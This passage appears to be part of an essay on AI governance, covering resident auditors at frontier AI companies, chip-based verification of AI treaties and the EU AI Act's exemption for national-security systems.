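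Scher suggests placing full-time auditors at companies capable of frontier AI research. The model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor could notice things a visitor would miss, such as an unexplained change to a classifier or a sudden meeting between the lawyers and the safeguards team. But she would see only what happened at the developer. An auditor would also have to be stationed at the agency to learn how it used a model on its own network.

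Baker and colleagues describe how countries might use security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use to verify compliance with an AI treaty. They warn that a determined government could probably get around these methods until researchers improve them. They limit their study to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. An agency could search a city's location records with far less computing power, and switching off a classifier for one account would use almost none.

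The EU's AI Act will require companies to document high-risk AI systems, keep logs and, in some cases, get an independent assessment, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An outside assessor could inspect a system that a European police force uses to identify suspects, but would have no right under the act to inspect one built only for an intelligence service.
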